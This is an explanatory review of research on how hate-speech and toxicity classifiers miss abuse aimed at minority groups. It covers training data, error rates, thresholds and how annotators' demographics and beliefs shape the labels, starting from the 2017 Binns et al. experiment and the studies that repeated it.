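# Missed hate speech against minority groups: what classifier research has found since Binns et al. (2017)

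## How hate-speech classifiers are trained and how their misses are counted

A hate-speech classifier is a program that reads a post and estimates whether it attacks people because of a protected trait, such as race, religion, sex, sexuality or disability. Social media companies and newspapers with comment sections use these programs because users write more than anyone can read. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia alone. All of these programs flag some harmless posts and miss some hateful ones.

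Researchers who study missed hate speech have increasingly asked whom it attacks. A classifier that catches most abuse of Jews but much less abuse of disabled people protects disabled people less well, even if it looks accurate overall. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), an early point of reference, Binns, Veale and colleagues trained some classifiers on men's judgements of Wikipedia comments and others on women's. They did not test how well the classifiers detected abuse of minorities, but later researchers did test this. "Minority" in this literature means a group that commonly faces discrimination, so the studies often include women.

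Early moderation software used lists of banned words. According to *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020), this worked badly because users learned the list and found ways around it, some harmless words contained swear words, and a word could be insulting in one sentence but fine in another. The usual method since then has been supervised learning, in which people label a large set of example texts and a program adjusts itself until its output comes close to their labels.

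### From posts to decisions

The Wikipedia Detox data are a good example because the researchers published every step. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, collaborated on the data, which consist of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each labeled by about ten paid crowd workers. One set of labels marks personal attacks. Another, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, marks toxicity and includes some demographic details about the workers.

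Collecting posts is difficult because abuse is rare. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9%, or roughly 340 comments. Because that gave a classifier little to learn from, they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. About 17% of these were personal attacks. Hate is even rarer on Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled public tweets from one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, averaged over eight languages. Dataset builders therefore tend to search for abuse, and where they search determines which kinds of abuse the model learns from.

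Annotators then label the posts. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question, which asked whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Workers had to pass a short test, and the researchers removed anyone who scored below 70% on the test questions, about the worst 2%. Even so, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

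When ten workers disagree about a comment, their judgments have to be combined into a label that a model can train on, a step called aggregation. Under a majority vote, a comment that seven of the ten consider an attack is labeled an attack, just like one that all ten consider an attack. The alternative is to keep the share, so the first comment gets the label 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that models trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority's judgment, because shares keep some useful information about dissent that a majority vote discards.

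The model itself can be quite simple. Binns and colleagues broke each comment into single words and pairs of words, kept up to 10,000 of these fragments, and fitted a logistic regression:

score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x measures how prominent one fragment is in the comment, each w is the weight for that fragment, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are close to the labels. A slur that never appears in the training comments has no weight in such a model. Newer classifiers start from a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They handle unfamiliar wording better, but they still learn to identify abuse from labelled examples. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

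A classifier gives each post a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, at which their classifier caught 63% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. In a random 100,000 comments with about 900 attacks, it would catch about 570 attacks, miss about 330 and wrongly flag about 340 harmless comments. They deliberately made the numbers of misses and false alarms nearly equal because they wanted to estimate how common attacks are and needed the two errors to cancel out. A moderator who wants to protect people from attacks has no reason to want the same balance.

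### Language models that work from a prompt

A large language model can classify posts without first being trained on labelled examples of hate speech. The user gives it a post and an instruction to classify it, perhaps with a full hate-speech policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from examples, while a prompted model is given the policy each time. The user can therefore change the rules by editing the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining.

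Training on labelled data is sometimes more accurate than prompting. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its prompted model. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model did clearly better on hate-speech tasks after training on labelled data than the same base model did with instructions alone. Both methods are commonly used, and *xList-Hate* (2026) uses both as its baselines.

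When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, it returned one verdict per tweet instead of a score, so there was no threshold to adjust. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) gets a score by asking a model the question in ten wordings and averaging the results. But the wordings aren't equivalent, since one asks about coded language and hate symbols and another asks only about explicit language. Whoever writes the prompt therefore chooses a definition of hate speech, as does whoever writes the annotators' instructions. Researchers also still need posts labeled by people to count a prompted model's mistakes.

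### Toxicity, hate speech and implicit hate

Much of the evidence on missed hate speech comes from tools built to detect something slightly different, such as toxicity. The best known is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. Programs send it text and get back scores between 0 and 1, chiefly for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

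Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The Wikipedia Detox workers rated comments on a similar basis, with five options from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". Neither definition requires an attack on a group, so "Learn to read, you idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. A polite paragraph arguing that Muslims should lose the vote is hate speech under most definitions, yet an annotator looking for rudeness may well rate it as non-toxic.

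A toxicity score may miss hate speech partly because it measures toxicity rather than hate speech. The service also offers an "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech, and Tonneau and colleagues used that one. The best classifiers still had trouble separating hate speech from other offensive posts. Among the tweets they scored highest, the false alarms were mainly profane or aggressive posts that attacked no protected group.

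Hate speech has no single definition. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes it as speech that attacks or promotes hate towards people on the basis of their actual or perceived identity, which is close to what most definitions share. Datasets disagree on borderline cases. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) points out that some messages labelled "hate speech" in one well-known dataset would not qualify under the definition used for another. Two studies can therefore report different miss rates for the same group partly because they count different posts as hate speech.

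Explicit hate uses slurs, threats or open insults. Implicit hate conveys the same hostility through stereotype, irony or coded language. For example, someone might post that bicycles have been vanishing ever since a certain family moved in, knowing that every reader on the street knows the family's ethnicity. None of the words is hostile, so a model that relies on word choice has little evidence of hate. Yin and Zubiaga count implicit hate among the main obstacles for classifiers, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the Perspective API systematically misses it.

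Kiritchenko and colleagues treat how a post expresses abuse and whom it targets as separate dimensions, but the two can be correlated. If people attack one group mostly with slurs and another mostly with insinuation, a classifier that is weak on insinuation will miss more of the abuse aimed at the second group, even if it has no flaw specific to that group. Comparing miss rates alone can't show whether the difference comes from a weakness on insinuation or from a flaw specific to the group.

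### Target, author and annotator

"Group" can mean the people a post targets, the people who write posts, or the people who label them, and its meaning shifts quite often in the literature. Suppose a Muslim woman writes a post quoting an anti-Muslim insult that a stranger shouted at her, and three non-Muslim men label it. One could ask whether software misses hate against Muslims, whether it wrongly flags what Muslims write, or whether Muslim annotators would have labelled the post differently. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

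Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times more likely to mark posts as offensive when the writer was Black. This finding is about false alarms by the author's group. It doesn't measure how much abuse of Black people the same detectors miss, and a detector could easily do badly on both counts. Binns and colleagues compared male and female annotators, not targets. To study targets, researchers need a record of whom each hateful post attacks, which annotators made in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

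### The error rates

Once a post has a label and the classifier has made a decision, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Hateful, according to the labels | Harmless, according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Classifier lets it through | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The rates used most often come straight from these counts:

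- Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- False negative rate, or missed hate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − sensitivity
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- False positive rate, or false alarms = FP / (TN + FP) = 1 − specificity
- Precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful = TP / (TP + FP)

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 hateful posts target group A and 500 target group B. The classifier catches 450 of the posts against A and 350 of those against B, so its overall sensitivity is 80%. That figure doesn't show that the classifier misses 10% of the abuse of group A but 30% of the abuse of group B. The overall figure is even more misleading when fewer of the posts target one group. If only 100 of the 1,000 posts targeted B and the two miss rates stayed the same, overall sensitivity would rise to 88%, although the classifier would still miss 30%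 of the abuse of group B.

Suppose the test set also contains 9,000 harmless posts, and somebody lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 500 hateful posts against A | 450 | 480 |
| Caught, of 500 hateful posts against B | 350 | 425 |
| False negative rate, A | 10% | 4% |
| False negative rate, B | 30% | 15% |
| Flagged, of 9,000 harmless posts | 180 | 900 |
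| False positive rate | 2% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses for both groups but increases false alarms fivefold, so that about half of all flagged posts are harmless. Whether the classifier has become fairer depends on whether the groups' miss rates are compared by difference or by ratio. The difference between A and B has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 11, but the ratio has grown from 3 to 3.75. A study that reports only one of these numbers can make the same change look like an improvement or a setback, so it helps to have the underlying rates.

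The trade-off is harsher on real platforms because hate is much rarer there. If 0.29% of 100,000 tweets were hateful, the classifier at its 0.5 threshold would catch 232 of the 290 hateful tweets and flag about 1,990 harmless ones, so roughly nine out of ten flags would be wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem in real systems, where no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. A company that won't tolerate so many wrong removals has to raise the threshold, which lets more hate through.

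One popular measure avoids the choice of threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of hateful post > score of harmless post), with ties counted as half

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a family of threshold-free measures for comparing how a classifier's scores vary between groups. These measures are useful, but a classifier with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. The Wikipedia attack classifier, for example, had an AUC of about 0.97 but missed 37% of attacks at its chosen threshold.

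An equal AUC for two groups does not guarantee equal protection. If every post about group B, hateful or harmless, scores 0.2 lower than the equivalent post about group A, the classifier ranks hateful posts above harmless ones equally well within each group, so the AUCs are identical. But with one threshold for both groups, it will miss more of the abuse of group B.

Good ranking is useful in itself when people make the final decision. Tonneau and colleagues found about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, a small enough set for human reviewers to start with.

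### Whose labels count as the truth

Researchers calculate all of these rates by assuming the labels are correct, so different labels produce different error rates for the same posts and classifier. Binns and colleagues tested the same classifiers against labels from different people and concluded that no classifier can be neutral about what counts as offensive.

Majority-vote labels can hide missed hate. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 150 of 500 hateful posts against group B, a false negative rate of 30%. It might also have let through another 100 posts that annotators from group B recognised as attacks but were outvoted on. Under the majority's labels those 100 posts are harmless, so the rate stays at 30%. Under the labels of the annotators from group B, the classifier missed 250 of 600, or 42%. A low miss rate may therefore mean only that the classifier misses the same hate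 as the people who labelled the test. The disagreement can also run the other way, when members of a group take less offence at a post than outsiders do.

The labels are also uncertain. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet and used the majority vote, but the annotators agreed only moderately. The lead researcher then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful, so one person's reading of the policy shaped the final set. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a check of two widely used datasets whose reviewers disagreed with 10 to 15% of the labels.

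Wulczyn and colleagues described their classifier as being as good as three crowd workers combined, but they measured this by how well it predicted the verdict of ten other crowd workers. The labels came from 4,053 people about whom the researchers knew little, and they acknowledged that these people's idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

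## The 2017 experiment by Binns and colleagues, and its repetitions

Many of the crowd workers who labelled the Wikipedia comments also gave their gender, age group and education. Binns and colleagues used this information to test whether classifiers pick up the standards of the people who label their training data. If men and women disagree about what is offensive, a classifier trained on men's labels might miss comments that women consider toxic. The researchers chose gender mainly because the data made it easier to draw equal samples of men and women than of age groups or levels of education.

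Binns and colleagues split both the training labels and the test labels by the annotators' gender. Each classifier therefore has one miss rate on women's test labels and another on men's. The split also let them change whose labels trained the classifier while keeping the test labels fixed, or the other way round. Later researchers have reused this design with other groups of annotators.

### Building the 30 classifiers

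The experiment used the Wikipedia toxicity labels, which cover about 100,000 comments with ten raters each. Of the raters, 55.6% were men, 28.6% were women, and 15.8% gave no gender or chose "other". If those shares held for each comment, a typical comment had five or six ratings from men and about three from women. Binns and colleagues dropped the raters without a stated gender and kept only comments that both men and women had rated.

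To even out the numbers, they randomly drew ten ratings by women for each comment and averaged them. They drew with replacement, so the same rating could come up more than once. They did the same with men's ratings and with a balanced mix. They repeated this ten times for each of the three groups of ratings, producing 30 training sets, and trained a logistic regression classifier on each, using counts of words and word pairs. They then tested every classifier on unseen comments with women's labels, men's labels and mixed labels.

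As a check, Binns and colleagues first trained a classifier on all the original labels. It had an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.96 for the best model by Wulczyn and colleagues. This is fairly weak, but good enough for comparing labels.

The resampling equalised the number of ratings but not the number of people who gave them. If only one woman rated a comment, all ten draws repeat her opinion. Women's averages are therefore based on fewer opinions than men's, so one unusual judgement changes them more. That alone could make women's labels harder to predict, even if women and men had the same standards.

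### Agreement among women and among men

Binns and colleagues first measured how far women agreed with other women, and men with other men. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two annotators of the same comment disagree. Dₑ is how often two labels picked at random from the whole dataset would disagree. On a scale with several steps, alpha can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

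When toxic comments are rare, people can agree on most comments simply because most are harmless, and alpha corrects for this. Suppose two people label ten comments. Both call one comment toxic, both call seven harmless, and they split on the other two. They agree on 80% of the comments and disagree on 20%. But 16 of their 20 labels are "harmless", so two labels picked at random would differ only about 34% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41.

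Binns and colleagues chose alpha because it can be calculated when some ratings are missing. In a blog post about the Wikipedia annotators, Rob (2017) thought alpha was unsuitable for some tasks but reliable for this one, where each person answered a few questions about many comments.

Alpha was 0.468 among women (95% confidence interval 0.457 to 0.478) and 0.494 among men (0.484 to 0.503). The intervals did not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, the difference is small, and the members of each group disagreed a great deal with one another.

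### What the classifiers missed

In the main text, Binns and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on men's labels had a sensitivity of 0.42 on women's labels, and those trained on women's labels had a sensitivity of 0.43. On men's labels, the figures were 0.46 and 0.47. The appendix has the full results, which are easier to compare as error rates.

| Classifiers trained on | Missed, women's labels | Missed, men's labels | Missed, mixed labels | False alarms, women's labels | False alarms, men's labels | False alarms, mixed labels |
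|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 57.3% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Men's labels | 58.0% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Mixed labels | 54.8% | 50.2% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |

All the classifiers missed about four percentage points more of what women called toxic than of what men called toxic. The gender of the people who labelled the training data made much less difference. Training on women's labels instead of men's reduced misses by 0.7 points on women's labels and by 0.3 points on men's, so only the 0.4-point difference could reflect something specific to women's standards. This is weak evidence that the classifiers learned the standards of the people who labelled their training data. There is stronger evidence that women's judgements were harder to reproduce, whichever gender's labels were used for training.

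The miss rate was higher on women's labels than on men's, by 4.0 points for classifiers trained by women and 4.4 points for those trained by men. The false positive rate was only 0.1 and 0.3 points higher. Binns and colleagues reported this as lower sensitivity, which means more misses, and almost no difference in specificity. However, they then wrote that both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women because they "exhibit more false positives" on women's judgements.

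Because harmless comments are far more common, even a small difference in the false positive rate adds up. Suppose women and men each called 1,000 of 10,000 comments toxic. Classifiers trained on men's labels would then miss 44 more comments on women's labels than on men's, and wrongly flag 27 more. For classifiers trained on women's labels, the differences would be 40 and 9. The sentence about false positives is therefore partly right, but it leaves out the missed toxic comments, which are the larger part of the problem. It also suggests the wrong remedy, since raising the threshold to reduce false positives would make the classifiers miss even more of what women consider toxic.

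The classifiers trained on mixed labels missed less on all three sets of test labels. They also had more false alarms on all three, so part of the gain may come from flagging more comments overall, which lowering the threshold would also do. An AUC for each set of labels would have helped to settle this. Mixing the labels did not close the gap, as these classifiers still missed 4.6 percentage points more on women's labels than on men's.

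The gap has several possible explanations. Women may have objected to comments without obvious swear words, which a model based on word counts is likely to miss. They also agreed with one another less, and their averages came from fewer people. To separate the last explanation from the others, one could shuffle the gender tags among the raters of each comment, so that three random people count as "women", and run the experiment again. If the gap remained, it would have nothing to do with gender. Binns and colleagues reported no such control, but *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) uses a similar one for hate-speech models that take annotators' demographics as an input. It shuffles the demographics, which keeps the overall mix but breaks the link between each person and their labels.

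Binns and colleagues compared the weights of individual words in classifiers trained on men's labels with those in classifiers trained on women's labels. Both kinds of classifier relied largely on the same terms, mostly swear words, slurs and insults. The most offensive terms tended to have larger weights in the classifiers trained on men's labels, and only a few had larger weights in those trained on women's. This could mean that men object more to swearing, or only that their labels were more consistent, since a word gets a large weight when the comments that contain it nearly always have the same label.

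### Whether women found the comments more or less toxic

Binns and colleagues also reported that women found comments less toxic than men did, based on women's average score being 0.043 lower. The opposite is probably true, because a lower score on the dataset's scale means a more toxic rating. Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, give the scores as −2 for "very toxic", −1 for "toxic", 0 for "neither", and 1 and 2 for the two healthy options. They found nearly the same difference, 0.048, and also found that women labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic.

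The simplest explanation is that Binns and colleagues averaged the original scores and misread the scale's direction. They don't mention reversing the scale or converting the ratings to 0 for harmless and 1 for toxic, and judging by the later count, women's average should have been higher than men's after either change. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) repeated the claim that women gave lower toxicity ratings on this dataset in the literature review of *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*

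Either way, the difference is only about 1% of the scale's range, but its direction affects how to interpret the missed comments. If women called slightly more comments toxic, the extra ones were probably borderline, and a classifier that looks for swear words would miss many of them.

### What the experiment left out, and the argument about neutrality

Binns and colleagues tested toxicity, not hate speech. The data did not record annotators' race, and the analysis did not consider whom each comment attacked. The 57% miss rate on women's labels therefore does not measure how often abuse of women was missed, since many of the comments that women called toxic may have been insults between male editors. Binns and colleagues wrote that they did not intend any general conclusion about gender and offence, and that they had not shown automated moderation to be sexist.

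They were more interested in arguing that no classifier of offensive speech can be neutral. People disagree about what is acceptable, so a classifier that follows one group's view will make more mistakes by another group's standards. Even if the annotators agreed completely, the classifier would still apply past standards to future comments, whereas in a healthy public debate people sometimes change their minds about what to prohibit.

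Binns and colleagues also argued that no formula can determine how much weight each viewpoint should get. Fairness research on decisions such as loans can start from anti-discrimination law, but they doubted that there is an equally definite standard for offence. Some communities want strict shared rules, while others want as many different people as possible to take part. In the latter, the right balance of errors depends on why people with under-represented views leave. False positives matter most if they leave because moderators delete too much, and misses matter most if they leave because of the abuse they read.

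This argument is convincing about offence, and it doesn't depend on the four-point gap. It applies less fully to hate speech, because most definitions of hate speech refer to protected traits, which give annotators a firmer basis for judgement than their own sense of offence. Annotators can still disagree about whether a post attacks a group. Even if no classifier is neutral, some are better than others. One that misses 58% of what women call toxic is worse for women than one that misses 20% with the same number of false alarms.

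### Repeating the gender comparison with a neural network

Excell and Al Moubayed repeated the comparison on the same toxicity data with BERT, the kind of neural network that newer classifiers build on. Half of their training and test comments were rated "toxic" or "very toxic", and the other half had one of the two healthy ratings. They left out comments rated "neither", which probably removed many borderline cases and made the task easier. They also tested the models on comments with all the offensive words deleted.

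| BERT trained on | Missed, women's labels | Missed, men's labels | Missed, women's labels, offensive words deleted | Missed, men's labels, offensive words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's labels | 20.1% | 14.7% | 35.0% | 30.5% |
| Men's labels | 23.2% | 16.3% | 37.1% | 32.1% |
| Women's labels, offensive words deleted | 20.6% | 14.7% | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Men's labels, offensive words deleted | 22.5% | 16.1% | 25.0% | 18.6% |

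The gap between women's and men's labels remained with BERT, which missed 5 to 7 percentage points more of the unaltered comments women called toxic than of those men called toxic. Training on women's labels helped more than it had in 2017, but it again helped on both women's and men's test labels. Excell and Al Moubayed averaged five training runs and reported only sensitivity for these models, so the models trained on women's labels may have done better partly because they flagged more comments of every kind.

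Deleting the offensive words raised the miss rate by 14 to 16 points for models trained on normal text. Models trained without those words did much better on the altered comments and about as well as the others on unaltered ones. This suggests a classifier can learn to depend less on swear words with little loss of performance, which would help it detect implicit hate. The test is rather artificial, though. If a comment consists of "you" and an insult, deleting the insult leaves nothing toxic, but the comment keeps its toxic label, so classifying it as non-toxic counts as a miss.

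Excell and Al Moubayed also trained BERT to predict an annotator's gender from a comment that the annotator had called toxic. Half of these annotators were women, but the model predicted "male" 67.7% of the time, especially for comments with many offensive words. Women and men had called such comments toxic about equally often. Excell and Al Moubayed concluded that toxicity classifiers trained on the data rely too much on men's opinions. That doesn't follow from this test, because a toxicity classifier never has to predict who labelled a comment. The miss rates are better evidence of a problem for women.

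### First language, age and education

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, applied the method to the Wikipedia labels for personal attacks and to more kinds of annotator. They had demographic details for 2,190 of the 4,053 workers. For each comparison, they kept only comments that at least six people from each group had rated, and drew six ratings per group. The mixed labels combined three ratings from each group. They trained 20 classifiers per group with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, drawing new annotators each time.

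They compared the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A statistical test then estimated how likely it was that two sets of 20 F1 scores differed by chance.

| Groups compared | Comments | Alpha within each group | F1 on mixed labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 5,501 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.838 / 0.829 | 0.83 |
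| Native / non-native English speakers | 2,547 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.816 / 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 8,478 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.883 / 0.863 | below 0.0001 |
| High school or less / more than high school | 3,968 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.873 / 0.839 | below 0.0001 |

Gender made no significant difference after training, although women again agreed with one another less than men did. Differences by first language, age and education remained.

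Al Kuwatly and colleagues thought their result for gender differed from the 2017 one because people judge personal attacks differently from toxicity. This is plausible, since Excell and Al Moubayed found a gap on the toxicity labels even with BERT. But Al Kuwatly and colleagues also had six women label each comment, whereas Binns and colleagues typically had about three. With equal numbers of men and women labelling each comment, classifiers no longer did worse on women's labels. Classifiers trained on men's labels had an F1 of 0.855 on women's labels and 0.850 on men's. Some of the 2017 gap may therefore have come from having too few women label each comment.

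A comment needed at least twelve raters to be included in the gender comparison. Most had about ten, so fewer than 5% of the 115,864 comments qualified. Those comments may not be typical, although Binns and colleagues got very similar results when they let each group label different comments.

First language had the largest effect. Classifiers trained by native speakers caught more attacks, with almost the same specificity. They also predicted non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained by non-native speakers did, with an F1 of 0.818 against 0.786, so the classifiers do not seem to have simply learned the norms of their own group. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers missed some attacks, which would then be labelled harmless in the training data. This matters for missed hate because, as Rob reports, critics had already pointed out that many of the Wikipedia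 annotators were not native speakers.

The pattern for education was similar. Classifiers trained on labels from people with no more than a high school education did better on everyone's labels, including those of more educated people. Age groups came closest to showing a real difference in standards. On the labels of people over 30, classifiers trained on that age group's labels scored 0.870 and those trained on younger people's labels scored 0.833. On the labels of people under 30, the two scored almost the same, at 0.858 and 0.853.

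Each set of 20 classifiers learned from the same few thousand comments and drew on the same workers, so the small p-values show only that these differences did not come from luck in training or in the draw of annotators from this pool. A new pool of crowd workers might not differ in the same way. Group membership explains little of the disagreement among annotators. If women and men had very different standards, a mixed group should agree less than either does alone. Alpha for the mixed group was 0.48, halfway between the figures for women and men, and it was also 0.48 for mixed groups by language, age and education. Age or education may partly stand in for annotators' beliefs, which are not in the dataset.

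### Splitting labels for hate speech

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, applied the method to three Twitter datasets in English and Italian. They knew nothing about the annotators' backgrounds, so they divided them into the groups that gave the most polarised labels. Models trained on one group's labels did better than a model trained on everyone's combined labels. Combining the group models improved the results further, mainly by catching more hate speech. But groups chosen because they disagree may not correspond to any social group, so this result can't show whether minorities and outsiders see different posts as hateful.

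The same researchers then recruited migrants, a targeted group, to label English tweets about Brexit (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021, *Whose Opinions Matter?*). They compared three migrants with three other annotators and built separate training labels for each group. This is much closer to the question of missed hate than a comparison of men and women on Wikipedia. However, with only three people in each group, one person with unusual views could account for much of any difference between them.

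### Separate pools of African American, LGBTQ and other raters

Goyal and colleagues, at Google and Jigsaw, used far more labels. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments on news sites. One third mentioned African Americans, one third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. The raters were American and formed three pools, one of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for 382,500 ratings in total.

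The pools differed only slightly on average. The odds of a more toxic rating were about 4% higher in the LGBTQ pool than in the control pool, and African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool. The odds of saying that a comment attacked an identity group were about 10% higher among LGBTQ raters and 6% higher among African American raters. The largest difference was in the odds of calling a comment a threat, which were 40% higher among African American raters. They were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment insulting.

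Disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out when ratings are averaged across all comments. On about 12% of comments, a minority pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All the African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. The reverse happened when another commenter complained sarcastically that a white man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill, not a terrorist. A classifier trained on the control pool's labels would therefore learn to miss the first comment and flag the second.

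It's hard to tell how much of the 12% reflects identity. Two random groups of five people from the same population would also differ by a point on some comments, and Goyal and colleagues did not report a comparison between two control groups. They found that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, against about 49% of those with none. That fits their explanation, but comments about race and sexuality may divide any two groups of people more than other comments do.

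They then trained one BERT model on each pool's labels and compared the models' AUCs on three existing test sets. One consisted of artificial sentences, another came from Civil Comments, and the third was HateCheck, a collection of short posts designed to expose particular weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers.

| Model | AUC, HateCheck | AUC, Civil Comments | AUC, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
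| Trained on the control pool | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective API | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

The models trained on the different pools' labels also differed, but their ranking depended on the test set. The LGBTQ model was the best of all on HateCheck and the worst on Civil Comments. Among the three new models, the African American model came last on HateCheck and first on Civil Comments. Goyal and colleagues did not report repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

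The pools had not labelled any of these test sets, so the AUCs measure how well each model predicted other people's labels, not how well the LGBTQ model detected what LGBTQ people consider toxic. Measuring that would have required splitting the test labels as well, as Binns and colleagues did and as ModelCitizens later did with targeted groups.

Goyal and colleagues also listed comments on which the models disagreed most. One gave homicide statistics for black and white Americans, with the black share of the population for comparison. The control model gave it a toxicity score of 0.178 and the African American model gave it 0.393. At a threshold of 0.5 both models would let the comment through, so the African American raters' labels more than doubled the score without changing the decision.

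Researchers who split both annotators and targets by race soon run short of labels. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation* (2026) models how Asian, Black, Latino and White annotators label posts about different groups. One of its two datasets, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, covers seven racial groups, but the analysis omits Middle Eastern people, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because too few posts had the necessary combinations of annotators and targets.

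## Surveys of how annotators' identity and beliefs change their labels

The Wikipedia data don't record annotators' beliefs, but other researchers have asked annotators about their politics and prejudices and compared the answers with their labels. On average, white, male and conservative annotators rate abuse of Black people as less offensive than other annotators do, but annotators' beliefs about race predict their ratings much better than their own race does. Classifiers trained on labels from annotators who find this abuse less offensive can learn to miss it.

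Waseem (2016), one of the earliest studies of this kind, compared amateur annotators from the crowdwork site CrowdFlower with feminist and anti-racism activists. According to *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), the amateurs were more likely to label a post as hate speech. People without expertise therefore don't always label too few posts as hate speech, although some of the extra posts they labelled may have been crude without attacking anyone. Larimore and colleagues (2021) studied tweets about Black people and found that an annotator's race affected the labels. In Sachdeva and colleagues' summary of that study, white and Black annotators differed most on tweets about anti-racist politics.

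### Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. No post had more than one of these features. The anti-Black posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", contained no slurs or swear words, so they resemble the implicit hate that is hard for classifiers to detect.

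The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions on racist beliefs came from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire, and covered denial of racial inequality and resentment towards racial minorities. Sap and colleagues correlated each attitude with participants' average ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

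| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist | Correlation with rating them as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | −0.21 |
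| Belief in one correct English | −0.17 | −0.15 |

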